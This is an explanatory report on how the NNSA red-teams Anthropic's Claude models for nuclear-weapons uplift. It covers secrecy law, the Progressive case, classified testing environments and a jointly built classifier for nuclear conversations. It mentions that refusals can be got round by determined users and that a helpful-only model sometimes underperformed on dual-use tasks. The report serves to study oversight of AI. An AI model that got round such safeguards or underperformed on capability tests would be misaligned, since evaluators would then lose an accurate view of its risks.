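# Government national-security agencies as outside testers of AI nuclear and radiological risk

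## Nuclear secrecy and why a company cannot run these tests alone

Companies that build the most capable AI models test whether the models could help someone kill large numbers of people. Their safety policies usually group the weapons involved as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The tests try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available sources. The companies do much of the biological and chemical testing themselves or pay private specialists to do it. For nuclear weapons, some have gone to the government instead. In the United States, that has mostly meant the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after the country's nuclear warheads.

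A company cannot run these tests alone, mainly for legal reasons. American law treats a large body of knowledge about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. A company without access to that knowledge cannot reliably tell whether its model has derived some of it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave roughly this reason for approaching the NNSA, saying that the information is so sensitive that a private company struggles to evaluate the risk alone.

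### Nuclear and radiological risk

Companies tend to report nuclear and radiological risk together, though the two differ considerably. Nuclear risk is the risk that a model helps someone acquire or build a nuclear explosive device, or obtain the material for one, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. American law calls this "special nuclear material", and governments guard it closely. Radiological risk is the risk that a model helps someone do harm by spreading radioactive material, either with a "dirty bomb", which scatters it with ordinary explosive, or by sabotaging a facility that holds it. A dirty bomb causes no nuclear explosion and would kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon, but it would contaminate streets and require a very expensive clean-up. Its ingredients are also easier to obtain. The U.S. Code has a separate term for such radioactive substances, "byproduct material",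 which includes radium sources that hospitals, firms and laboratories use.

The secrecy rules follow roughly the same line. They cover atomic weapons and special nuclear material, and they do not mention byproduct material. The government presumes that information about nuclear explosives, the critical steps in making their material, and military reactors is secret. It presumes that information concerning only public health and safety is open, though separate rules protect the security plans of particular nuclear plants. The wording leaves some room for doubt, because the code defines atomic energy as energy from any "nuclear transformation", which might include ordinary radioactive decay and so might make a dirty bomb an atomic weapon. Even so, under these presumptions a private expert can write and mark a fair test on radiological harm, up to a point, while secrecy stops the same expert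 quite early on nuclear weapons. A score on either test is also weak evidence about the other.

### Who holds the expertise

The US Army built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project during the Second World War. In 1946 Congress transferred the program to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission and kept the wartime controls on information, according to a history of nuclear classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The Commission no longer exists, although the statutes still refer to it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now licenses civilian reactors, and the Department of Energy (DOE) runs the nuclear weapons program. DOE also decides which nuclear information is secret, through its Office of Classification.

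*NNSA teams up with AI company* (Salem, 2025) describes the NNSA as DOE's semi-autonomous agency in charge of maintaining the stockpile. Stockpile work is the largest part of what the agency does, but it also helps secure weapons-usable material around the world, studies what a terrorist's device might look like so that response teams could find and disable it, and sends specialists when radioactive material goes missing. These duties matter as much for AI testing as stockpile work does, because they require people to think about how an outsider with limited means would try to build such a device. Wendin Smith, an NNSA official, told Axios of a "national security imperative" to test whether AI produces outputs that carry nuclear or radiological risk (*Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024).

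Most of the technical knowledge is held one level further down, in DOE's national laboratories. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers the rest of the weapon. Contractors run all three, so the scientists are not civil servants, but they hold government clearances and work under DOE's rules. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, so its knowledge of weapons is held in records, computer simulations and the memories of a fairly small number of people. Some of those people later retire or move to private firms, but they are still bound to keep the secrets.

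### The Atomic Energy Act

Nuclear secrecy started with scientists. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of possible limits on AI research, describes how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold results in 1940 because he feared Germany would use them. One unpublished measurement might have corrected a German error; without it, the German project continued with a poorer approach for the rest of the war. Knowing that a route leads nowhere, or that a rival has wrongly abandoned a good one, can save years of work.

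Congress turned this habit into law in 1946 and rewrote the law as the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. At its centre stands a category called Restricted Data. In the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry, which follows the Act, the category takes in all data on three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

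Data leaves the category only when the government declassifies or removes it. The definition covers "all" such data, regardless of who produced it, where, or whether the government has ever seen it, so lawyers call the information "born secret". In *AI "Born Secret"?*, an analysis from Princeton University, Zhang and Henderson say the doctrine applies even to an undergraduate who discovers the information independently.

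Ordinary state secrets, by contrast, are governed by an executive order, which the president issues to federal agencies. Information starts out open, and an official has to decide that it needs protection. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. These secrets can expire on a set date, whereas Restricted Data stays secret until someone at DOE decides to release it.

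DOE's rule, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes the doctrine less absolute than its slogan suggests. Under the text in force in July 2026, new information that fits the definition is presumed secret until the Director of the Office of Classification decides. To classify it, the Director must find that its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defense and security, and may not classify it if there is significant doubt. The Director weighs, among other things, how widely known the information already is and whether it would help terrorists. If a private party generates the information without a government contract, only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify it, and must do so in writing. DOE must then announce the classification in the Federal Register, but need not reveal what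 the information is.

It is unclear how these rules fit together for a private company. The presumption of secrecy applies immediately, but the formal decision requires a cabinet member's signature, which may never come. Until then, the company cannot be sure whether the information it holds is a nuclear secret.

The same rule covers material that consists entirely of open facts. If two unclassified facts make a classified statement when combined in a specific way, a trained official may classify the combination. A large collection of unclassified items can also become classified because of its selection, arrangement or completeness. Unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify anything. These clauses are a problem for language models, which mostly select and arrange what people have published.

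Access to Restricted Data requires both a clearance, which the government grants after investigating a person's background, and a need to know the particular information for one's work. The provisions that begin with *Policy of Commission* in the U.S. Code apply both conditions to military personnel, who may see Restricted Data if their duties require it and their agency finds that the access will not endanger the common defense and security. Even a weapons designer at Livermore may see only what the work requires. Getting a few engineers cleared would not solve an AI company's problem, because the answers would have to stay on approved computers in approved rooms, and most of the colleagues who built the model could not see them. The Act also forbids exchanging Restricted Data with other nations outside specially authorized agreements, which shuts out most foreign developers and testing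 institutes.

Under *Communication of Restricted Data* in the U.S. Code, a person who discloses Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or to give a foreign nation an advantage, faces up to life in prison. If the person only has "reason to believe" that the data will have such a use, the penalty is up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both. These penalties apply even if the person obtained the data lawfully. Under the neighbouring section, acquiring Restricted Data is a crime only if the person intends the injury or the advantage, so a company does not break that section by finding something alarming in a transcript. Zhang and Henderson add that the Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who is "about to" violate the Act.

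They also point out that the government could cite a company's public warnings to show that it had "reason to believe" its model's output would do harm. AI companies regularly warn that their models may soon pose CBRN risks, so on this reading a developer that says nothing would be in a slightly better position than one that is candid.

### The case of The Progressive

The government has gone to court once to stop a publisher from printing information, arguing that it was born secret. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a clearance, wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works, using publicly available material and interviews with scientists and DOE employees. In February 1979 an editor sent the draft to DOE and asked the department to verify its technical accuracy. DOE officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered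 to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could be published. The magazine declined, and the government sued.

The magazine argued that the article only assembled what anyone could find with a diligent search. The government replied that some of the content had never appeared in print, and that the danger came from setting out certain concepts together for the first time. Judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, sided with the government and issued a preliminary injunction, which he believed to be the first of its kind in American history. He could not find some of the article's concepts in the public realm. He also gave weight to the skill it had taken to recognize the relevant public pieces and put them in order.

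His reasoning about harm is relevant when companies argue over uplift. He feared that the article could help a medium-sized country already trying to build a hydrogen bomb avoid failed approaches and finish sooner. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since the job takes a large industry and many able scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote. He also thought that wrongly allowing publication would be a worse mistake than wrongly restraining the press, because a court could later lift the restraint but could not undo a nuclear war.

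The case never reached a final ruling. While the appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur researcher that covered much of the same ground, and the government gave up. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, reports that the article came out in November, but nonetheless thinks that Warren's opinion still guides judges. The opinion binds no other court, and no higher court has decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own deductions secret. Mark and Scher class a secrecy scheme for research as a "classic prior restraint", which American courts presume to be unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Warren held, on affidavits alone and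 without a trial, that Morland's article met that test.

Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a court would hold a model liable for communicating Restricted Data even if it had pieced the data together from public sources. That seems too confident, because the prediction relies on one preliminary order in a case that the government abandoned, and DOE's rule requires the Secretary's written decision before private information formally becomes Restricted Data. But a company's lawyers could advise it to avoid the subject even without a high chance of losing.

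The editor's letter is the part of the story closest to AI testing, because in it he asked DOE to check the accuracy of an answer that an outsider had produced from open sources. He eventually got that assessment through the court case. To win its injunction, the government filed an affidavit from the physicist Hans Bethe, who stated that the manuscript described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons. The judge then found that the article was more accurate and more comprehensive than anything in the public literature, which gave readers who might have dismissed Morland as a crank a reason to believe him.

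### What a capability test needs

To find out whether a model gives real help towards a weapon, a tester needs a threat model, questions, correct answers, and people able to grade the model's output, and secrecy makes each of these harder to get.

A threat model describes who might misuse the system, what resources they have, and where in their project help would make a difference. Warren's medium-sized country is one case, and a terrorist group with a small quantity of stolen material is another. Anyone can sketch such cases from published history, but it is harder to know which steps have stopped or delayed past programmes, because much of the evidence is held by intelligence services and the laboratories. Some analysts hold that the real obstacle is getting the material, and that knowledge is hardly an obstacle. A company that misjudges which steps are hardest will test the wrong things.

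Good test questions have to cover the steps that matter for nuclear weapons, and a list of those steps is itself sensitive. DOE's classification guides detail what is secret, but even the unclassified guides go only to people with a need to know, so a company cannot look up what to avoid. Checking each question separately is not enough either, because DOE could classify a set of several hundred harmless-looking questions as a compilation if someone who knows the field chose them.

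A company also needs correct answers to grade the test against. It could take them from the open literature on weapon design, but that literature contains errors, and the people who could correct them are forbidden to. Under DOE's rule, anyone with access to Restricted Data "must not confirm or expand upon" the accuracy of suspected secrets in print, so a mistake can go uncorrected for decades. The government has the right answers but is not allowed to give them to a company whose staff and computers lack clearance. The remaining option is to have someone work out the answers from scratch.

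Suppose a company hires an excellent physicist who has never held a clearance, and she marks the model's account of some difficult step as correct. If she is wrong, the test was worthless. If she is right, the company now has a page containing a working answer and an expert's confirmation that it works, which fits the definition of Restricted Data fairly well. The rule calls for protecting material under review as at least Secret until a decision is made, which a normal office cannot do. The company has probably committed no crime, given what the statute requires about intent, especially if it locks the page away and calls DOE. But it has created a nuclear secret, and a better grader will create more of them. Marking an answer wrong can also be informative, because it rules out an approach that doesn't work.

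Hiring a retired weapons designer does not help much. He would know whether a model's answer was right, but his secrecy obligations would stop him from telling an uncleared employer. The no-comment rule concerns the open literature, and a model's answer is not quite the same thing. But a model that has learned from the open literature will often repeat it, and a former designer will not want to risk prison by relying on that distinction.

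A student project from 1976 shows how little an outsider can check. John Aristotle Phillips, a physics undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb from public sources, and Zhang and Henderson treat this as proof that doing so is easy. Phillips claimed that almost any intelligent person could design one. He may have been right, but he never built the bomb, and only people with a clearance could determine whether his design would have worked, which they may not discuss publicly. Zhang and Henderson worried that AI models were approaching the level of such a student. The leading models have since gone well past it, and a tester without a clearance can't judge their designs any better than Phillips's.

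A company can still test a model by itself on subjects that are presumptively unclassified, such as basic physics, engineering, civilian reactors and the general effects of nuclear weapons. A model that fails at reactor physics is unlikely to be much use to a bomb designer. A pass is much less informative, because the model might also know things that are not in the public literature. A company can also check whether the model refuses dangerous requests, but refusals do not show what the model knows, and a determined user may get round them.

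DOE's rule requires anyone who generates or possesses material that potentially contains Restricted Data, and who intends to publish it, to send it to the department for review first. This is manageable for a report with a few sample answers. But a model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned, could also contain the secret. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter the output. If it publishes them, anyone can try to extract the secret, and the company can't recall them. Zhang and Henderson conclude that the weights themselves might then be born secret, an idea no court has considered. They also point out that informal conversations with officials may suit a handful of large laboratories, while smaller developers have no clear way to ask for an evaluation.

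### The contrast with biology

Biology has no Restricted Data, and DOE's rule lists biology and medicine among the basic sciences that it presumes to be unclassified. The government can classify its own research on biological weapons under the executive order, but it has no equivalent power to make a private virologist's discovery secret from the moment it is made. Most of what a tester needs is in journals and textbooks, and thousands of people in universities and companies have the training to apply it. An AI company can therefore hire some of them to write hard questions, agree on the answers and mark the model's replies, all in-house. Testers usually hold back the most dangerous questions out of prudence, but they are free to show them to a second expert who disagrees.

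Private testing in biology still has limits. Much of the skill involved is manual and hard to capture in written questions, and governments know things about past weapons programmes that they do not publish. A company may have good reason to ask an agency for help with its threat model, but it can still run a test if the agency refuses. In a brief in the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists warned that recombinant DNA might one day also reveal means of destruction that ought not to be published. Nearly half a century later, Congress has not passed a law for biology that resembles the Atomic Energy Act.

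### What to ask of any arrangement

Putting government testers in charge solves the problem of the missing answers but creates others. The agency does not normally have the company's model, engineers or records of how people use the product, and the company may be unwilling to share them. When Anthropic worked with the NNSA, it had to protect user data and the agency had to protect classified information, so each lacked information the other held. Testing Claude in a classified government cloud was an early attempt to work within these limits.

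These arrangements differ a great deal in detail, and an outsider can learn most about them by asking why the developer brought the government in or decided against it, what information moved in each direction, and what the result could not show. The developer may have needed secret knowledge, but a legal duty, a wish for official approval or the hope of government contracts would each lead to a different sort of test. An agency that shares example questions gives the company far more to work with than one that replies with a single word. A developer may announce that its model passed while the questions, scores and passing standard remain secret, and readers must then trust two parties that both had reasons to want the arrangement to look successful.

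## Testing Claude inside a Top Secret government cloud

In the first half of 2024, Anthropic let nuclear specialists from the NNSA question its model Claude 3 Sonnet inside a classified government computing environment to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic says it was the first frontier lab to work with the NNSA and DOE's national laboratories on evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment. That claim is hard to check, because another developer's classified test might never have become public.

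### The pilot and the later models

Anthropic has given two dates for the start of the partnership. Its web posts give April 2024, as does Axios. The *System Card* (2025), Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4.5, dates the "formal partnership" to February 2024. Both dates may be right if the two sides signed an agreement in February and needed until April to get a model running, but Anthropic has not explained the difference.

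The American government classifies secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much damage their disclosure would do. Computers approved for Top Secret material are kept separate from the public internet, and only people with the right clearance may use them. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business.

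A test of this kind is possible because a language model consists of its weights and the software that runs them, and can run without a connection to the company that made it. A copy on a government machine will answer questions as well as a copy on Anthropic's, and the questions stay on the government's side. Ordinary use also leaves the weights unchanged, so a tester can type in a classified question without it reaching the commercial version of Claude. Such installations normally work this way, but neither side has published the details of this one.

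Anthropic made the tests public through Axios on 14 November 2024, about seven months after they began. The pilot was to run through February 2025, which gave the NNSA time to red-team a second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by attacking it as an adversary would. Axios first reported that the two sides had extended the pilot to February, then corrected the story. Anthropic did not disclose any findings but said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests.

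The pilot was also not a condition of release, since Anthropic had unveiled Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, about five months before it described the NNSA's testing of the model as current work. By contrast, the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 with the AI Safety Institute, a body in the US Commerce Department, provided for tests before a model's public release.

Anthropic cited the government's unique expertise as the reason for the tests, but they also had commercial value. AI companies were competing for government contracts, and a week before the tests were disclosed, Anthropic had announced a partnership with AWS and the software contractor Palantir to offer Claude to American intelligence agencies. Running Claude in a Top Secret environment for a safety test also showed other agencies that it could be done. The safety motive may still have been sincere, but Anthropic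 stood to gain from the tests even if they taught it very little.

The partnership survived the change of president in January 2025, though Axios had doubted that such partnerships would. In February 2025 Anthropic took part in DOE's "1,000 Scientist AI Jam", where scientists from several national laboratories tried AI models on research problems from their own fields and on national security applications. Anthropic provided Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released that week. The company presented the event as a step beyond security testing, so it is not evidence that the NNSA red-teamed 3.7 Sonnet. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that NNSA staff had spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment before the two sides began to work on safeguards, and that the evaluations were continuing. It did not name the models, and its later accounts refer only to "our AI models". Claude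 3.5 Sonnet is therefore the last model that Anthropic has identified in these accounts as tested by the NNSA.

### What goes in and what comes back

Anthropic has not disclosed which version of the model it hands over. The version that customers use has been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic also makes "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training and other safeguards, and it relies on them heavily in its own tests for weapons risks. For Claude Opus 4.5, it ran automated tests on several versions, some of them helpful-only, and reported the highest score that any of them reached. It ran the red-teaming and the trials with human participants on a helpful-only version alone.

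The choice of version matters a great deal for a nuclear test, because a refusal from the customer version does not show whether the model could have answered. A poor answer from a helpful-only version is much better evidence that the model lacks the information. By September 2026 Anthropic was giving some outside testers versions without the refusal training, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. The card's general description of this practice does not mention the NNSA. Tests of these versions can still understate a model's abilities. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of harmful or dual-use biology tasks.

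There is no public account of the NNSA's test conditions, so it is also unknown what tools the model had. In its biology tests, Anthropic gives the model search and research tools, adds software that lets it work through long tasks, and rewrites its prompts after studying the failures. A computer cut off from the internet cannot offer live web search, though testers could load documents onto it. If the NNSA only put questions to a model without these additions, it tested a weaker system than paying customers can use, but it may well have done more.

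Anthropic does not share its users' conversations with the NNSA, so the agency's testers must work out how a malicious user would approach the model rather than learn this from real attempts.

Less is known about what the government sends back. Anthropic writes in the Opus 4.5 card that the NNSA shares only "high-level metrics and guidance" with the company, to protect sensitive nuclear information. The questions, Claude's answers and the experts' marking presumably stay with the government, although nobody has published a list of what may leave. Anthropic doesn't define "metrics", which could mean a percentage, a rating on a coarse scale, or a statement that one model did better than the last. The most specific thing Anthropic is known to have received is a list of warning signs, written so that staff without clearances could read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier for nuclear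 conversations.

This restriction weakens the company's own checks. For Opus 4.5, one Anthropic team wrote up the evidence on dangerous capabilities and a second team criticized the write-up before the chief executive and another senior official decided which safeguards the model needed. The second team can examine the questions, answers and scoring for biology, but for nuclear risk it has only a summary from the NNSA. If the figure in that summary rose from one model to the next, the team could not check whether Claude had improved or the NNSA had changed its questions.

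Keeping a bad result inside the classified environment would also make the fault harder to fix. If Claude gave an NNSA tester a correct account of something secret, the transcript would stay on the government's computers, but the same model would still be running on Anthropic's commercial servers, where any customer could try the same question. To get the fault fixed, the NNSA would have to tell Anthropic something about it, and a more precise description would reveal more about which of Claude's answers was right. A vague warning would protect the secret better but might leave Anthropic's engineers unsure what to block.

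### What the system cards report

Anthropic uses its system cards to explain why it considers a new model safe enough to release. The Opus 4.5 card, from November 2025, lists ten kinds of biological evaluation and reports the results in some detail. For instance, Opus 4.5 scored about 48 percent on an image-based test of practical virology knowledge, compared with an average of about 22 percent for human experts. Sceptics, including biologists without a security clearance, can therefore dispute the choice of test or the threshold.

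Nuclear and radiological risk share one five-sentence paragraph. In it, Anthropic writes that it runs no internal evaluations of either. It describes its partnership with the NNSA and says that the results are not published but inform safety measures the two develop together. It then mentions the restriction to high-level metrics and guidance, and ends by presenting the partnership as proof of its commitment to rigorous outside testing. The paragraph contains no score, threshold or statement that the NNSA had tested Opus 4.5 in particular.

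Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, repeats the same paragraph almost word for word. Opus 4.6 was a stronger model, and in one of Anthropic's biology trials the participants who used it did about twice as well as those who worked without it. The card does not show whether the NNSA noticed any comparable change in what Claude could do on nuclear questions, or whether the agency had tested or even received Opus 4.6 before its release.

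Anthropic nonetheless concluded that neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 crossed CBRN-4, a threshold that covers nuclear weapons. Under its safety framework at the time, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a model would cross CBRN-4 if it could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, the kind of user Judge Warren worried about in the *Progressive* case. The reasoning Anthropic published for Opus 4.5 is only about biology, and in it the company paraphrased the threshold as raising a second-tier state's *bioweapons* programme to the level of a first-tier one. The nuclear part of the decision therefore rested on whatever the NNSA had reported privately. Anthropic also admitted that it had a limited understanding of the likely attackers and what they would need, partly because it lacked access to restricted information.

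Anthropic later changed both the threshold and the layout of the cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, has a section on chemical and biological evaluations, but its table of contents lists none on nuclear or radiological risk. The same is true of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The weapons thresholds in these cards are called CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts a team would need to develop new ones. Neither definition mentions nuclear weapons or radioactive material.

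As of early October, the short summaries of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on Anthropic's Transparency Hub also contain no nuclear result (Anthropic, 2026). They give the company's conclusions on chemical and biological weapons, on models that act against their developer's intentions, and on automated research.

Anthropic may have concluded that a risk the government tests needs no threshold in a company policy, or it may have had nothing to add to a paragraph it had already published twice. Its falling-out with the federal government in 2026 could also have interrupted the work. A missing section is weak evidence for any of these explanations. One threshold in the newer cards could in principle cover nuclear weapons work, because it concerns models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and Anthropic gives weapons development as an example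 of such research. But the company judges its models against that threshold mostly by their effect on its own AI research, which has little bearing on bomb design.

### The cloud for Restricted Data

On 30 June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a new cloud, built with AWS, for information that is both Secret and Restricted Data. The agency called it the first cloud to receive "enterprise authorization" for such information, which appears to mean one approval for all the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites.

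Restricted Data is defined by its subject and can be classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Approval for Top Secret material therefore doesn't automatically cover Restricted Data, and a system approved for Secret Restricted Data isn't allowed to hold a Top Secret intelligence report. So the 2026 cloud is not simply a more secure version of the environment Anthropic described in 2024.

The agency already had other clouds, including classified ones. In June 2025, according to MeriTalk, the NNSA's chief information officer, James Wolff, said that the agency had launched its fifth enterprise-wide cloud and that many of these clouds were classified. A few months later, Sandia Lab News (2025) described an award for the team that built a Secret-level Microsoft cloud on the agency's national security network. The NNSA claims only that the combination of a cloud, an agency-wide authorization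 and Secret Restricted Data is new. An agency spokesperson made the same narrow claim in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*.

The 2024 tests may still have had access to Restricted Data. Anthropic's posts give the classification level of the earlier environment but not the categories of data it could hold, and a narrower authorization could have allowed Restricted Data. The difference would matter mainly for grading Claude's answers. On a system that holds Restricted Data, an expert can compare an answer with the classified documents and record exactly where they agree. Otherwise, a cleared expert can still make a useful judgment from memory, but may have to write up the comparison on another system, which is slower.

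The NNSA plans to use the new cloud for engineering, simulation and data analysis, and for its share of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific research with AI. Its announcement does not mention testing commercial models for risk. The cloud could help with such testing by letting weapons scientists at separate sites examine the same model and compare findings, but so far this is only a possibility.

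Speed may constrain testing as much as secrecy does. At an AWS conference in Washington, the head of the NNSA, Brandon Williams, said that the government no longer set the pace in AI and could not keep up if its purchasing cycles took five to seven years. Testers face the same problem over months rather than years. The 2024 pilot ran for about ten months and covered two named models. In 2026 Anthropic published the cards for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in little more than three months, and released Opus 5.5 later in September. An agency that took as long as the pilot did would usually be testing a model that customers had already replaced.

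### What a pass would mean

Anthropic does not publish the results, so outsiders can only infer from its continued release of models that Claude has passed. Some outside experts whom WIRED quoted in October 2025 doubted that a pass would mean much. They argued that if Claude was never trained on secret nuclear material, it would produce none under either careless or excellent questioning, so a pass would not show how thoroughly the NNSA had probed it.

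Opus 4.5 was probably trained on little, if any, classified material. Anthropic lists its training sources as public web pages, data from outside companies and contractors, conversations that users agreed to share, and material that Anthropic generated itself. The list does not include classified documents, which Anthropic could not lawfully have obtained for training. However, some secrets have leaked onto the open web over the years, so the training data may include a few without anyone at the company knowing.

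Experimenters deal with this kind of doubt by running a positive control, which means trying the test on a sample known to contain what they are looking for. The NNSA could train a copy of a model on classified documents inside its own environment, then check whether its testers' questions bring the contents out. If they did, a test in which Claude revealed no classified information would be much stronger evidence that it contains none. Neither the agency nor Anthropic has reported such a check. It would be awkward to run because the trained copy would itself be a nuclear secret and could never leave that environment.

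The objection is weaker if the testers were not looking for memorized secrets. A model trained on most of the open literature on physics, metallurgy and explosives might combine facts that no single author had put together, or infer a missing step. Howard Morland did something like this after reading far less, and DOE has a rule on compilations because it takes the possibility seriously. On this view, the lack of secret training data does not undermine the tests, because a malicious user would have the same model with the same gaps. The few public descriptions of the tests fit this reading. For example, Wendin Smith's statement to Axios was about dangerous outputs in general and did not single out memorized secrets.

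This seems the better account of what the tests are for, and if it is right, a pass does provide some information about the model the NNSA tested. But it doesn't resolve the experts' worry about thoroughness. Getting a model to make an inference takes more skill than getting it to repeat a memorized fact. The tester may have to break a problem into parts, correct the model's mistakes and persist for days, and a version with better tools or more time to reason might succeed where the tested one failed. Good testers inside the NNSA may have done all of this.

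A pass that depends on weak reasoning also goes out of date quickly. If Claude 3 Sonnet was harmless because it had never seen the relevant documents, its successors might be harmless for the same reason. But if it simply could not combine the information it had, its result is little evidence that Opus 5.5, which reasons far better, is harmless. The argument that answers the experts' objection to the tests therefore also makes it more important that the NNSA repeats them on each major model, and Anthropic's accounts do not show that it has.

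The published descriptions also concern what Claude will write, which is only part of uplift. To measure the rest, a tester would compare people working with the model against similar people working without it, as Anthropic does in some of its biology trials. A nuclear version would need participants who could seriously attempt a weapons problem and a secure place to store their work. The NNSA is one of the few bodies that could organize such a trial, but there is no public information on whether it has.

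Neither side of the argument can prove its case publicly. Anthropic cannot publish the questions, and it says it receives only summaries of how Claude answered them. The NNSA has the full record, but publishing the details of a pass would reveal to adversaries which routes to a weapon its experts consider worth testing, and publishing the details of a failure would reveal what to ask Claude. Critics can't show that the testing was shallow without seeing it, and a critic with the clearance to see it could not discuss it publicly.

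Much of the information outsiders lack is probably not secret, though. Anthropic or the NNSA could likely say which models the agency has tested, whether it tested them before release, whether the refusal training was still in place, what tools the model had and how many hours the experts spent, without describing any of the questions. It would also help to know whether the agency has ever asked Anthropic to delay a release or change a model. Anthropic already publishes several of these details for its biology tests.

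## The nuclear conversation classifier built by Anthropic and the NNSA

A government agency can learn what a model is able to do by red-teaming it, but this does not stop anyone from misusing the model. Only the developer can do that, and Anthropic's staff could not see most of what the NNSA had learned about Claude. On 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced a partial workaround. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier that the company developed with the NNSA and DOE's national laboratories, an AI system that sorts nuclear-related conversations with Claude into concerning and benign.

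Building a classifier takes much less secret knowledge than building a capability test. A classifier may be able to flag someone who seems to be working on a weapon based only on what such people tend to ask about, whether or not Claude answers correctly.

### From red-teaming to a classifier

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA's staff gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators that Anthropic's team was allowed to read. The indicators distinguish conversations about developing a nuclear weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's account does not quote any indicators, so outsiders cannot tell how specific they are. They probably go beyond vocabulary, because reactor engineers and bomb designers use many of the same words.

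Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier that could identify concerning queries in real time. The company compares it to an email spam filter but does not explain how it built the classifier. One common method is to give a language model the list as written instructions and have it label each conversation. Another is to train a smaller model on many labelled examples. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, Anthropic used synthetic prompts to both train and test the classifier, but Anthropic mentions them only for testing. The discrepancy matters for the results because classifiers usually do better on examples they were trained on than on new ones.

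To check the classifier, an expert had to judge whether it labeled conversations correctly. But Anthropic could not show its users' conversations to the NNSA's experts, who could not tell Anthropic everything they knew.

Synthetic prompts, which are made-up test questions, solved both problems. The NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of others, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic could show these prompts to the government without exposing any customer's conversations. The NNSA had chosen its examples for people outside the government to read, so Anthropic could work on them without receiving the secrets behind them.

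Every prompt had an expected label, harmful or benign. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then revised its approach based on the agency's feedback and repeated the cycle to make the classifier more precise.

This gave Anthropic much more information than the summaries it gets from the capability tests. It received a list, some sample questions and repeated comments on its own attempts. Even a verdict without an explanation is informative, because each disagreement shows Anthropic where the government draws the line. Several hundred verdicts might show that line quite clearly, so the NNSA presumably had to consider what its feedback revealed as a whole, as DOE's rule on compilations requires.

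The classifier is likely to be weakest on the questions that depend most on secret knowledge, and adding more prompts would not fix this. Some questions may look harmless to anyone without a clearance but alarming to a weapons designer, because only the designer knows why the answer matters. The NNSA could not put such a question on the list, or mark it as concerning in a test, without giving away part of the secret. For the same reason, the synthetic test could not have measured this weakness. The NNSA could cover the question with a broader indicator, but that would also catch more innocent conversations.

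### The August 2025 results

Anthropic reported that, in what it called preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the benign prompts. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. It labelled the other 5.2 percent of the harmful conversations benign. Axios at first reported this error as benign conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected its story.

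Anthropic did not say how many prompts of each kind it used, but the three figures are enough to work out the proportions. The calculations in the rest of this section are not Anthropic's. The classifier labeled every benign prompt correctly, so all its errors were concerning prompts that it missed. It missed 5.2% of those, so if *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, it mislabeled 0.052 × *p* of all prompts. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, so that share is also 1 − 0.962, or 0.038. Therefore *p* is 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 0.73.

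About 73 percent of the test prompts were therefore concerning, give or take two points because the published figures are rounded. In a set of 300 prompts, that is roughly 219 concerning prompts and 81 benign ones. The classifier missed about 11 of the 219. Given a sample of that size, the true detection rate on prompts like these is between about 91 and 97 percent.

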